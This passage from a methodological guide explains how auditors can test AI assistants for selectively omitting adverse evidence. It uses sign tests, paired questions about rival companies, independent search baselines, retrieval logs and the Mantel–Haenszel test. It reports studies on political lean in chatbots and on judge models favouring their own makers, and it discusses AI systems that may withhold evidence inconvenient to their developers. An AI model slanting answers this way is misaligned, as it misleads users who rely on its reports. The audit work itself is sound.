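Sampling error is a smaller worry. With 168 questions, a rate of 54.7% has a margin of about ±7.5 percentage points, which leaves GPT-5 well above the 40% line. The margin matters more when ranking the systems. GPT-5's rate is 8.4 points below YouChat's, and a gap of that size between two independent samples of 168 could easily arise by chance. Comparing the two systems question by question would be more precise. Some systems may also have had fewer than 168 usable answers, since no whole number of answers out of 168 gives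 the published 54.67%.

### Testing the direction

The direction needs its own test, and the simplest is the *sign test*. The auditor sets aside every answer that presents both sides or neither, which leaves *n* one-sided answers. If the system has no preference and the evidence is evenly balanced, each of these is as likely to omit the adverse side as the favourable side, like a coin toss. The chance that at least *k* of the *n* omit the adverse side is

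$$P = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}.$$

If 15 of 20 one-sided answers omit the adverse side, *P* is 2.1%, and most auditors would treat that as evidence of a direction. If 14 do, *P* is 5.8%. The test isn't very powerful with only 20 one-sided answers, since a system that omits the adverse side in 70% of such answers would reach 15 in only 42% of audits.

A 2026 *Washington Post* investigation shows why an objection can undermine the rate of one-sided answers without undermining the direction in which they lean. The newspaper asked six leading models political questions. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. The *Post*'s article, as it appears in the Jewish World Review, reports that the model behind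 ChatGPT gave exclusively right-leaning positions just once.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the *Post* limited answers to 30 words, which may leave no room for a second side. Its author usually got both sides under more realistic conditions. This is a good objection to the 80% figure, but it doesn't explain why the side that fit into 30 words was nearly always the same one. If a model gave 25 one-sided answers and 24 leaned left, the chance of a split that lopsided would be less than one in a million by the sign test. The essay replies that forced short answers bring out a model's latent tendencies, and that what matters is whether the model compensates for them in normal use. On that view, the *Post* found a real lean, but under a condition that few users meet.

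Omission alone can give an answer a political slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which users read AI answers on contested subjects. Users saw one answer as left-leaning. It argued that abolishing the death penalty promotes fairness, without mentioning victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

Röttger and colleagues' study is the largest pooled design of this kind. They started from five collections of real conversations between users and chatbots and grouped the political prompts into 212 issues. Annotators then turned requests for writing help into 3,916 templates by replacing the subject with a blank. Combining every issue with every template, in neutral, positive and negative versions, gives about 2.49 million prompts. They tested ten models from six families on 636,000 of these prompts, built from 1,000 of the templates.

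Another language model then placed each text on a five-point scale from only positive to only negative, with a separate label for refusals. On 500 texts that two of the researchers had labelled, it often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never labelled a positive text as negative. Its ratings are therefore better suited to testing the direction of a pattern than to counting one-sided answers, which depends on the boundary between "only" and "mostly".

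Every model had a majority stance on more than 70% of the issues when the prompts were neutral. To find out whether these stances leaned towards a party, the researchers compared them with votes on iSideWith, a website where volunteers record their political opinions. On 17 of the 20 issues that matched, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. If the models were equally likely to be closer to either party, the probability of 17 or more out of 20 would be about 0.13% by the sign test.

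The study has hundreds of thousands of texts, but the calculation counts each issue only once because texts on the same issue are related. It doesn't count the models separately either, because their stances were nearly identical. The 20 issues were those that happened to match, and visitors to iSideWith choose to take part, so the result may not hold for US politics in general. Röttger and colleagues say they can't determine from their data what caused the lean. For example, it may come from training models to be kind and fair, with no party in mind.

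Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two sides more directly in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They paired 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked a model to write a paragraph, give evidence or make an argument that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong. Combining the 50 pairs with four judgements and five templates gave 1,000 pairs of answers per model. A judge model read the two answers together and scored the difference in treatment as 0 for none, 1 for slight or 2 for frequent.

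The test is whether the model supplies the case against Reagan as readily as the case against Obama, because many of these prompts ask for one side and a one-sided answer isn't a fault in itself. This comparison is close to the swap in the definition of selective omission. The judge works from a list of 38 techniques in seven categories. One category, information selection, covers cherry-picked facts, missing context and attention to only one side's failures.

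A score of 100% would mean that the judge saw no asymmetry in any pair. In the main comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.3%, and the best commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4%. An older model, Claude 3 Opus, scored slightly higher, at 48.6%, in a separate comparison of past releases. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat opposing subjects alike, and its score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%.

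These scores mix missing evidence with loaded words, hedging and tone, so two answers with equally complete evidence can still score badly. The judge records which side each asymmetry favours, but the headline scores use only its size. A model that favoured the left in half the pairs and the right in the other half could get the same score as one that always favoured the left. An auditor using this method to look for withheld evidence would need to score information selection separately and apply the sign test to the recorded directions.

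The scores also depend on the judge and on the version of the product. GPT-5.5's answers scored 26.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge and 41.7% with Claude Opus 4.7. When the researchers gave Claude the instructions on political even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its website, its consistency score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, while a separate helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. An auditor studying what the public sees should therefore test the public website, even though collecting answers through the API is easier.

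### Comparing questions with and without a stake

Pooled answers may lean one way because of the material the system learned from or because the evidence itself leans that way. To link the lean to somebody's interest, the auditor has to show that it is stronger when that interest is present. Economists had to solve the same problem when they studied newspapers.

Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2011), in *Partisan Bias in Economic News*, studied how US newspapers cover economic figures. A newspaper may print many stories about unemployment under a Republican president because it is biased or because unemployment is high. The researchers therefore controlled for the actual figures and compared newspapers that usually endorse Democrats with those that usually endorse Republicans. Relative to the Republican-endorsing papers, the Democratic-endorsing papers gave high unemployment more coverage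 under Republican presidents than under Democratic ones. The political leanings of the papers' readers did not explain the difference.

Both groups of newspapers cover the same economy, and the test measures only whether the gap between them changes with the president's party, so no one has to decide how many stories about unemployment are correct. The researchers also tested three other subjects. The results for the trade deficit were similar but less robust, coverage of the budget deficit catered somewhat to readers' tastes, and coverage of inflation showed no partisan bias. An auditor who runs four independent tests at the usual 5% level has a 19% chance of at least one false positive, so it helps to name the main test before collecting answers.

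For an AI system, the auditor can pair each question about the provider or a sponsor with the same question about a company of similar size and prominence. For example, the auditor could ask "What safety complaints have regulators made about company A?" and then ask the same about company B. The auditor keeps only pairs where sound adverse evidence exists about both companies, and the labeller records whether each answer includes it.

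Suppose company A's assistant answers 100 such pairs. It includes the adverse evidence about both companies in 60 pairs and about neither in 10. In 22 pairs it omits only the evidence about A, and in 8 it omits only the evidence about B. The 70 pairs with equal treatment don't favor either company, so the auditor applies the sign test to the other 30. If the assistant were equally likely to favor either company in those pairs, the chance of it favoring A in 22 or more would be 0.8%. Across all 100 pairs, the assistant omits adverse evidence in 32% of the answers about A and 18% of the answers about B.

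Company B may simply have had a more famous scandal, which any system would find more easily. The auditor can check this by putting the same questions to an assistant from company C, which has no stake in either. If *r* is the rate of omission, with the assistant's maker as the first subscript and the subject of the question as the second, the excess is

$$D = (r_{AA} - r_{AB}) - (r_{CA} - r_{CB}).$$

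If company C's assistant omits adverse evidence in 24% of answers about A and 20% of answers about B, then *D* is (32 − 18) − (24 − 20), or 10 points. The four points that both assistants share probably reflect how easy the evidence is to find. The other ten are specific to A's assistant. *D* is less certain than the original 14-point gap because it combines the sampling errors of four rates. With 100 questions per rate and no allowance for the matching, its margin of error is about ±16 points, so an auditor would need more pairs before accusing company A of anything.

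An auditor can compare answers over time instead of between companies. If a publisher signs a commercial deal with an AI company, the auditor can compare answers about that publisher before and after the deal, and do the same for publishers that signed no deal. The second group helps separate the deal's effect from that of a model update in the same month, which would affect both groups.

Röttger and colleagues' results show a one-sided pattern of this kind. Across the 212 issues, models from different companies mostly took the same positions, and the two issues with the widest disagreement both concerned Chinese politics. Qwen and DeepSeek, the only models in the study developed primarily in China, were often neutral about internet restrictions in China, while the others leaned negative. They mostly wrote positively about China's political system and almost never negatively. Since these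 models otherwise resembled the rest, a general tendency to write positively doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the setting in which each model was developed may have shaped it. Training data, Chinese law and a deliberate choice by the developers are all possible causes. The researchers found the two issues by searching the results for disagreement, and they didn't check whether the texts left out relevant evidence.

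None of these studies compared a system's answers about its own developer with its answers about rivals. Anthropic's test of an early Claude Opus 4.5 snapshot used invented news stories about Anthropic, but no matching stories about another laboratory.

Phan and colleagues' data allow a small check of whether models acting as judges favour their own company's models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek each made one of the four judges and one of the models under test. Given how strict each judge was and how well each model did overall, GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 1.5 points higher than expected, Gemini 2.9 points higher and Claude 0.6 points higher, while DeepSeek scored its own 0.5 points lower. If each judge were equally likely to score its own answers above or below expectation, at least three of the four would score them above it 31% of the time, so this is no evidence of favouritism.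 It would still be sensible to keep the audited company's model out of the labelling, since excluding it has little downside.

Comparing assistants from different companies fails when all the companies share the same interest. Every AI developer has a stake in what people read about AI regulation, so their assistants could all leave out the same evidence. In this case the auditor needs to compare answers about AI with answers about matched subjects from another industry. Two of the issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most consistently neutral were the societal impact of AI and the impact of social media on society. This shows no sign of special treatment for AI, but it is only one pair, and an answer can be neutral in tone and still leave out evidence.

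### When the evidence is unequal

Equal treatment is wrong if one side has much better evidence. Critics accuse journalists of false balance when they give a fringe claim the same space as an established finding, and an audit that penalised every one-sided answer would push AI systems towards the same mistake. Röttger and colleagues accept one-sided answers in the clearest cases. About 25 of the issues in their study concern crime or hateful ideology, and they see nothing wrong with a model that always writes negatively about domestic violence.

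It is harder to judge issues on which voters disagree but the evidence isn't evenly split. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote in favour of reducing carbon emissions, which Röttger and colleagues treat as notable because Americans are divided about it. Voters' opinions can show that a model's answers differ from the views of many users, but they are a poor guide to what a fair selection of studies on emissions would contain. Counting studies also can't settle the part of the dispute that is about values, such as how much people today should pay to protect people later.

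Mirrored topics have the same difficulty. Phan and colleagues list false balance as a manipulative technique, yet their score assumes that the two subjects in a pair deserve similar treatment. One pair is systemic racism and rugged individualism. A model asked for evidence that each is good should find much more for individualism, and the judge could reasonably mark that difference as either bias or accuracy.

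Unequal evidence can also produce a false alarm in the sign test, even when the imbalance is modest. Suppose that 60% of the sound evidence on each question is favourable, and a system cites three items at random. All three are favourable in 21.6% of answers and all three adverse in 6.4%, so among the one-sided answers, 77% omit the adverse side. In general, if a share *p* of a large evidence pool is favourable and an answer cites *m* items, the expected direction is

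$$\frac{p^m}{p^m + (1-p)^m}.$$

In a sample of 20 one-sided answers, this system would omit the adverse side in about 15, a result that had a probability of 2.1% when the auditor assumed balanced evidence. The auditor can avoid the mistake by estimating *p* from an evidence pool and using that estimate instead of 50%.

The stake comparison handles unequal evidence better, because an answer can favour one side as long as the system applies the same standard to both companies. If regulators have upheld ten complaints against company A and one against company B, answers about A should contain more criticism. The auditor can match individual complaints of similar seriousness and count how often the system reports each. This matching also tests a defence that a developer can give for almost any single omission, which is that the criticism was weak. If that is the real reason, its assistant should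 leave out equally weak criticism of rivals just as often.

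## Building an independent search as a baseline

To estimate how much of the evidence on a question is favourable, the auditor needs to collect a pool of evidence without using the audited system. If this evidence pool is biased towards one side, it can create a false shortfall or hide a real one.

The best pool is a complete list of everything the answer could have reported, compiled by someone with no stake in which items it reports. In 2008 the political scientist Tim Groeling used the television networks' own polls as such a list to study their news coverage. A network has the result of every poll it commissions, so it can't claim it never saw the ones it left out. It can still claim some were dull, so a fair comparison is between good and bad results of similar news value.

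Trial registries provide such a baseline in medicine. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* describes a 2008 analysis of antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including 38 positive and 24 negative studies. Journals published 37 of the positive studies as positive. They published only 3 of the negative studies as negative, and another 5 in a form that made them look positive.

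Suppose an AI system picks its citations at random from those 45 published papers. About 7% of them will be adverse, because 3 of the 45 papers are. If the auditor's pool comes from journals, its adverse share is also 7% and the system shows no shortfall. If the pool comes from the registry, its adverse share is 24 out of 62, or 39%, and the same system seems to omit most of the adverse evidence. Both comparisons are correct, but the journal pool tests only how the system chose among published papers, while the registry pool tests every step from trial to answer, including journal publication. An auditor who wants to blame the system for the larger shortfall has to show that the system could have found the unpublished results when it answered.

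### Five kinds of baseline

Few disputes have a registry, so the auditor usually has to choose among less complete baselines.

| Baseline | Independence | Coverage | Cost | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional search engine | Fair, unless the audited company runs it | Broad, but shallow if the auditor stops at the first page | Low | Evidence missing from the answer, whether or not the system fetched it |
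| Second AI system | Weak, as models share training material and habits | Broad, but with few citations per answer | Low | The same, except for omissions that both systems make |
| Expert bibliography or systematic review | Strong | Deep on long-running questions, thin on recent events | Low if one exists, high if not | The same, plus evidence that search engines rank too low |
| Trial registry | Strong | Nearly complete in its field, nothing outside it | Moderate | The same, plus unpublished results and papers that misreport their own trial |
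| The system's own retrieved set | None | Only what the system fetched | Low where logs exist | Only evidence that the system fetched and then left out |

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, splits the chance of a citation into two factors, which in the terms used here are

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

Suppose a system cites 24% of the favourable pages in the pool but only 12% of the adverse ones. The search might have fetched 60% of the favourable pages and 30% of the adverse ones, with the model citing 40% of each fetched group. In that case, the imbalance comes from the search. Alternatively, the search might have fetched 60% of each, with the model citing 40% of the fetched favourable pages and 20% of the fetched adverse ones. The imbalance then comes from the model's selection. An outside pool alone gives the same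 citation rates in both cases. If the auditor also has the retrieved set, they can tell the two cases apart, and the developer will know which component to fix.

An auditor can tell whether an answer misreports a source by reading the cited page, without a baseline. But if the source itself is misleading, the auditor also needs a registry. For example, if an answer faithfully summarises one of the five negative antidepressant studies that journals presented as positive, the auditor can find the problem only by checking the registry.

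### How little two searches have in common

An obvious way to use a baseline is to count how many of its pages the answer also cites. Researchers usually express this as the *Jaccard similarity* of the two lists, which is the number of items that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The similarity score runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Two lists of ten pages that share three have seventeen different pages in total, so their similarity is 3/17, or about 0.18. This is lower than most people would guess from "three in ten" because the denominator includes the unshared pages of both lists.

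For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues collected responses to 11,500 queries in December 2025 from three Google products: the first page of ordinary search results, the AI Overview that Google often displays above them, and the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search on. All three returned sources for 7,439 queries. The average similarity between their source lists was 0.18 for AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 for Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 for AI Overviews and Gemini. The lists averaged about nine sources in each product, so differences in length don't explain the low scores. On debate questions, the closest to what an auditor would ask, the similarity was 0.24 for AI Overviews and ordinary results, but only 0.10 for Gemini and AI Overviews and 0.11 for Gemini and ordinary results.

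Some of the difference is chance variation between runs. When the researchers ran 100 of the queries twice at the same moment, ordinary search scored 0.78 against itself, AI Overviews 0.66 and Gemini 0.46. These scores are far higher than those between products, so most of the difference comes from how each product searches.

Conventional search engines disagree just as much, so an auditor who treated low overlap with Google's ordinary results as a warning sign would have more reason to suspect Bing than either of Google's AI products. Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on the same 100 queries using rank-biased overlap, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists, and the two engines scored 0.14. On the full set of queries, Google's ordinary results scored 0.23 with AI Overviews and 0.21 with Gemini.

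*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) uses 4,706 queries to compare Google's ordinary search with five generative systems: AI Overviews, Gemini, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The comparison includes Google's top 100 results instead of the first page alone. On average, 53% of the websites that AI Overviews consulted were missing from the top 10 and 27% from the top 100. Extending a Google baseline from 10 results to 100 therefore roughly halves the number of unmatched websites with little extra effort, though many remain unmatched.

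They also repeated the queries about two months later. Compared with the first round, Google's ordinary results scored 0.45 and AI Overviews scored 0.18, the same score Grossman and colleagues found between AI Overviews and ordinary search on a single day. The two studies used different queries, but the match suggests that a baseline collected two months late could differ from the answers for reasons that have nothing to do with either side. The auditor should run the baseline search on the day the system answers.

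Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. They sent 55,936 queries to six AI engines (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot) and two conventional ones (Google and Bing). Of all the websites that appeared in the results, 38% came up in both groups, 37% only in the AI engines, and about a quarter only in Google or Bing. The 37% depends partly on how many engines were in each group, because a third conventional engine would have found some of the websites that now count as unique to AI. The study also compares whole websites, which is more lenient than comparing pages, because two engines that cite different articles from the same newspaper count as a match.

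Zhang and colleagues found no citations in 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's. An auditor can't compare sources for those answers and has to count claims instead. It helps to check how often a system cites anything before designing an audit around its citations.

Low overlap is expected when many pages would suit a question equally well. If 33 pages suit it and two engines each pick ten at random, they will share three on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.18. If 200 pages suit it, they will share an average of one page for every two questions. Tannenbaum uses the same reasoning to calculate the overlap expected by chance between lists of a given length. A low score mostly reflects how many acceptable pages the web holds, and is very weak evidence that anyone left out the inconvenient ones.

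### Comparing sides instead of pages

High overlap with the baseline does not rule out withheld evidence. Suppose the baseline for a question consists of ten pages, two of them adverse. One system cites three of those pages and seven others, and two of its ten citations are adverse. Its similarity to the baseline is only 3/17, or 0.18, but it has not selectively omitted adverse evidence. Another system cites the eight favourable pages from the baseline and replaces the two adverse ones with favourable pages from elsewhere. Its similarity is 8/12, or 0.67, but it has removed all the adverse evidence. An audit that treats low overlap as a sign of withholding would flag the first system instead of the second.

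The comparison therefore has to be about which side the sources favour. The pool and the cited sources don't need to share any pages, provided that they draw on the same underlying evidence and the labellers treat them alike.

Kirsten and colleagues provide some evidence that different pages can carry similar content. They used a language model to list the concepts in the results for each query, then measured what fraction of them each system mentioned. Google's ordinary results covered 78% on average and the five AI systems between 71% and 78%, even though their links differed so much. But the concepts an AI system mentioned overlapped with Google's by only 60% to 68% per query. Similar coverage of topics also doesn't guarantee similar treatment of the two sides, because an answer can mention a concept such as "side effects" while playing them down.

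A smaller test in the same study used questions that allow only a yes, a no or a mixed answer, and had a language model label each of Google's top ten results accordingly. All ten results had the same label for only 16% of the questions. The AI systems gave mixed answers 26% of the time and took a side in the rest. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a single answer always gets one label and ten results can get three. Still, the 16% figure suggests that one page of search results usually contains some disagreement, so a simple baseline will often be enough to show that a second side exists. It is less suitable for measuring how strong that side is. Kirsten and colleagues also analysed only the titles and snippets of search results, not the full pages.

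### Pages the system read but did not cite

Using the system's own retrieved set as the baseline avoids the problem of different search methods. If the system fetched ten pages and four were adverse, the auditor knows it found those four.

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the gap between reading and citing can be. The study analysed 13,929 answers, with their search logs, from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The answers came from 11 search-enabled models in March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models listed a median of 10 relevant pages per answer and cited 5. Google's Gemini models listed 4 and cited none, and OpenAI's GPT-4o models listed 2 and cited 2.

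The researchers wanted to know whether AI companies credit the websites they use, so they didn't record which side each page took. An uncited page may repeat a cited one, so for an audit of withheld evidence, the number of uncited pages matters less than which side they take. If 4 of Sonar's 10 pages were adverse and it cited 5 without regard to side, 2 of the 5 would be adverse on average. A statistical test is needed to judge whether a run of lower numbers is more than chance.

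GPT-4o's record looks the best of the three, but Strauss and colleagues think that OpenAI's logs listed little beyond the pages the model ended up citing. Their main evidence is that 7% of the pages GPT-4o cited didn't appear in its own log. The model may have cited some of those from memory, but if it retrieved any of them, the log was incomplete. If a log contains only the cited pages, the retrieved and cited sets are identical, so their adverse shares are equal by construction and the system passes the audit no matter how much it left out. An auditor should therefore treat a log with no uncited pages as missing data. Even a log with many uncited pages could lack the ones that matter, and an outsider has no sure way to check.

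Newer interfaces provide more information. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected answers to 651 questions about US home internet service daily for 90 days. They then used the companies' programming interfaces to put the same questions to the small models that had produced the ChatGPT and Gemini answers, 13 times on 11 days. ChatGPT's interface returned the model's search queries and a ranked list of the pages they found. On average, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. Virtually all of the 22,315 pages it cited were on its lists, so these logs don't have the defect that Strauss and colleagues found.

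The replay also shows that conventional search results are a poor substitute for the retrieved set. Chen and Koudas took ChatGPT's queries, ran them on Google and Bing within a day or two, and looked for the pages ChatGPT had retrieved. Google's top 50 results contained no match for 97% of those pages. About half of the pages came from websites that appeared in those results, so ChatGPT was often reading different pages of the same websites. A page that ranks first on Google may never have reached the model, in which case its absence from the answer would not be evidence of how the model chose among the pages it read.

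Rank strongly affected which pages ChatGPT cited. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its lists, 12.2% of those in sixth to tenth place and 3.5% of those in eleventh to twentieth. If adverse pages tend to rank lower, the model will cite fewer of them even if their conclusions have no effect on its choices. The auditor can separate the effect of rank from the effect of a page's conclusions by comparing adverse and favourable pages at the same rank.

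The kind of page mattered too. At equal rank, the odds of a citation for pages on the companies' own websites were 1.71 times those for other pages. The ratio was 0.30 for Reddit threads and 0.34 for comparison pages. Chen and Koudas didn't label pages as favourable or adverse, but complaints about a provider are more likely to appear on Reddit than on its own website. A preference for official pages could produce a substantial adverse shortfall even if the system had no preference about conclusions. It would still be selective omission if the system left out complaints in favour of praise of equal quality, so the auditor needs the quality grades here too.

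Rerunning a question cannot show what the system read for an earlier answer, because ChatGPT rewrites its searches every time. Two runs on the same day shared only 2.7% of their search queries and 15% of their cited pages. The auditor should therefore collect each answer together with its log, which requires the programming interface. Because the interface may behave differently from the public website, a reasonable compromise is to measure the shortfall on the website, which readers use, and run the same questions through the interface to find where evidence is lost. The study covers only commercial questions and small models, so the figures may differ for political questions or larger models.

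### How a baseline can lean

An expert bibliography can be a biased baseline, because experts find many studies by following references, and scientists tend to cite studies according to their results. This tendency is called *citation bias*. In *Scientific citations favor positive results* (2017), Duyx, Urlings and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of citation bias from many disciplines and found that studies with positive results are cited more often.

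*Selective citation in scientific literature* gives an example from research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Studies with statistically significant results, and those concluding that the chemical harms health, were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as the others, even after the researchers allowed for study design. If an auditor builds the pool by following references, a bias of that size would turn an even split between more-cited and less-cited kinds of study into roughly 60 to 40.

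A "positive" study can be adverse or favourable to a manufacturer, depending on the subject. A positive study of bisphenol A finds harm, which is adverse evidence if the auditor has named the manufacturers as the party to watch. A positive study of a drug finds a benefit, which favours its manufacturer. Scientists' habit of favouring positive studies therefore inflates the adverse side of the first pool and the favourable side of the second, so the auditor has to work out the direction of the bias for each subject.

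Citation bias doesn't always favour positive results. The James Lind Library's *Citation bias* describes a 1995 study of reviews of pneumococcal vaccines, in which trials that did not support the vaccine were twice as likely to be cited as those that did. Publication dates may explain this. All seven trials in adults published before 1980 supported the vaccine and six of the seven published later did not, so reviewers who simply preferred recent work would have cited the unsupportive trials more. An AI system that favours recent pages would produce the same misleading pattern. The auditor can check for this by comparing how often the system cites adverse and favourable items from the same years.

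A direct database search avoids relying on which papers other authors chose to cite, but it can still miss findings that abstracts leave out. Duyx, Swaen and colleagues point out in *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias* (2019) that researchers stress positive findings in their abstracts, while most database searches cover only titles, abstracts and keywords. A paper on ten outcomes may mention the two with positive results in its abstract and report the other eight only in its tables. Even a careful systematic review of one of those eight can miss the paper.

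A second AI system is the baseline most likely to share the faults of the first. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took more than 63,000 passages from 1,746 papers on language processing, hid the sentences containing citations, and had six language models write replacements. The models cited other work less critically than the human authors had. They also relied too much on popular and older papers, most of all when citing work to draw a contrast, for which human authors more often used recent, little-known work. If models look for opposing evidence in famous papers when it is in obscure ones, two AI systems will miss the same items.

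*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports similar results from earlier experiments by Algaba and colleagues (2025). Models asked for reference lists strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious journals or conferences, which reinforces the advantage such papers already have. The models also reportedly favoured more recent work, whereas Liu and colleagues found a preference for older papers. The tasks were different, and the auditor shouldn't assume that a system favours newer or older papers without testing it. Both results concern academic references that models suggested, not web pages that they retrieved.

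Conventional search results are also skewed toward certain sources. Grossman and colleagues found that ordinary Google results were more likely than AI Overviews or Gemini to include popular websites and pages from educational and government institutions, while the two AI products were more likely to include pages from websites that Google owns. Google Search is therefore a questionable baseline for auditing Google's AI answers, particularly on subjects where YouTube and news publishers differ.

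Publishers' own decisions can also create a shortfall. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 popular publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that both Google Search and AI Overviews often used but Gemini never cited. All of them had told Google not to use their pages for Gemini. If most of the critical reporting on a company comes from publishers like these, a baseline drawn from Google Search will contain it but Gemini's answers won't. The model did not pass over these pages, because it was not allowed to use them. The auditor should calculate the shortfall with the blocked pages included, to measure what readers miss, and again without them, to test how the system chose from the pages it could use.

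### Assembling the pool

Every baseline is biased in some way, so a pool should combine several that are unlikely to share the same bias. For a medical question, these could be a registry, a recent systematic review and two conventional search engines run by companies other than the one under audit. For a question about a company's conduct, court and regulatory records could replace the registry.

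Adding more AI systems widens a pool quickly, but each adds so many new pages that it is hard to know when to stop. Tannenbaum collected the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited for commercial questions about software. On the ten questions all four answered, a single engine supplied between 11% and 43% of the pages the four found together. The sample is very small and the author's company sells services in this field, but the result fits the low overlap in the larger studies. Pages found this way are best used as leads for the auditor to check, because they reflect the citing habits of AI systems.

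The auditor should choose search terms as carefully as the search engine, because a search for "benefits of melatonin" will find favourable pages and a search for "melatonin doesn't work" will find adverse ones. The auditor should write neutral terms first, then add matching pairs of terms for the two sides and read the same number of results for each. This doesn't guarantee the right proportions, since one side may run out of sound evidence after three pages. The auditor has to apply the quality and materiality rules to remove the filler that follows.

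The overlap between two searches can help the auditor estimate what both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the first search finds $n_1$ items, the second finds $n_2$ and they share $m$, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose two searches find 12 and 10 adverse studies, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 15, and the auditor already has 14. The searches also find 20 and 18 favourable studies, with 9 in common. The estimated total is 40, and the auditor has 29. The auditor's pool is therefore 33% adverse (14 of 43), but the estimated totals imply 27% (15 of 55). An even-handed system that drew on all the evidence would appear to fall more than 5 percentage points short on adverse studies, only because the auditor found a larger share of the adverse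 studies than of the favourable ones. The auditor can correct this by looking for more favourable studies until the coverage of the two sides is similar.

The method assumes that finding an item in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. Famous studies break this assumption because every search finds them, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is most reliable when the two searches work differently, such as a registry and a web search engine, and least reliable when both are AI systems.

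Once the pool is complete, the auditor should save the full text of every page with the date, since pages change and disappear. The auditor should also record which search found each item, whether its publisher blocked the audited system and whether the page was behind a paywall. The auditor can then recalculate the adverse share for each baseline separately. If the cited sources have a lower adverse share than the registry, the review and both search engines, bias in one of those baselines can't explain the result. If the share is lower than in only one baseline, the auditor should examine that baseline before the AI system.

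## Testing whether adverse sources are missing more than chance allows

Once the evidence pool is labelled, the auditor can count the adverse sources in the answers and compare the total with the number an even-handed system would cite. The calculation is easier than deciding which pages the system could have been expected to cite and whether some deserved a citation more than others.

This section uses one invented example throughout. An auditor asks a system 100 questions. Each question has its own pool of 20 documents, 8 of them adverse, and each answer cites 5 documents from that pool.

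### From one answer to a hundred

If the system ignores side and every document has the same chance of a citation, the five cited documents are like five cards dealt from a shuffled deck of 20. Two of the five will be adverse on average, because 8/20 of 5 is 2. The chance of exactly *a* adverse citations follows the *hypergeometric distribution*, which covers draws without replacement:

$$P(a) = \frac{\binom{8}{a}\binom{12}{5-a}}{\binom{20}{5}}.$$

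There are 15,504 ways to choose five documents from 20, and 792 of them include no adverse document. An even-handed system will therefore cite no adverse sources in 5.1% of answers, one in 25.5%, two in 39.7%, three in 23.8%, and four or five in 5.8%.

One answer with no adverse source therefore proves little. An even-handed system would give about five such answers to the 100 questions, so an auditor who looked for one would almost certainly find it.

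The total over all the questions is much more informative. An even-handed system would cite about 200 adverse documents. The variance for one question is

$$5 \times \frac{8}{20} \times \frac{12}{20} \times \frac{15}{19} = 0.947,$$

so the variance for 100 independent questions is 94.7 and the standard deviation is about 9.7. Suppose the auditor finds 160 adverse citations. The adverse shortfall is 40, or about 4.1 standard deviations (*z* = −4.1). An even-handed system would fall that far short about once in 50,000 audits.

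This calculation is the *Mantel–Haenszel test*, which Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for medical studies that combine several groups of patients. Each question supplies a two-by-two table of adverse and favourable documents, cited and not cited. Over all 100 questions, the tables add up to this:

| | Cited | Not cited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 160 | 640 | 800 |
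| Favourable | 340 | 860 | 1,200 |
| Total | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The system cited 20% of the adverse documents and 28% of the favourable ones. In general, if question *i* has $N_i$ documents in its pool, $K_i$ of them adverse, and the answer cites $n_i$ documents, $a_i$ of them adverse, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\sum_i \left(a_i - \dfrac{n_i K_i}{N_i}\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \dfrac{n_i K_i (N_i-K_i)(N_i-n_i)}{N_i^2 (N_i-1)}}}.$$

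Many textbooks give the square of this number, which is 16.9 here.

The test is *stratified*: it calculates the expected number of adverse citations separately for each question, then adds these numbers together. This matters when pools differ. Suppose one question has 16 adverse documents out of 20 and its answer cites two documents, while another has 4 out of 20 and its answer cites eight. An even-handed system would cite on average 1.6 adverse documents for each question, or 3.2 out of ten in total. But half of the 40 documents are adverse, so an auditor who merged the two pools would expect five and report a shortfall that doesn't exist.

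A question whose pool contains no adverse documents adds nothing to the shortfall or the variance. The auditor can leave such settled questions in the audit without harm, but they don't count towards the sample.

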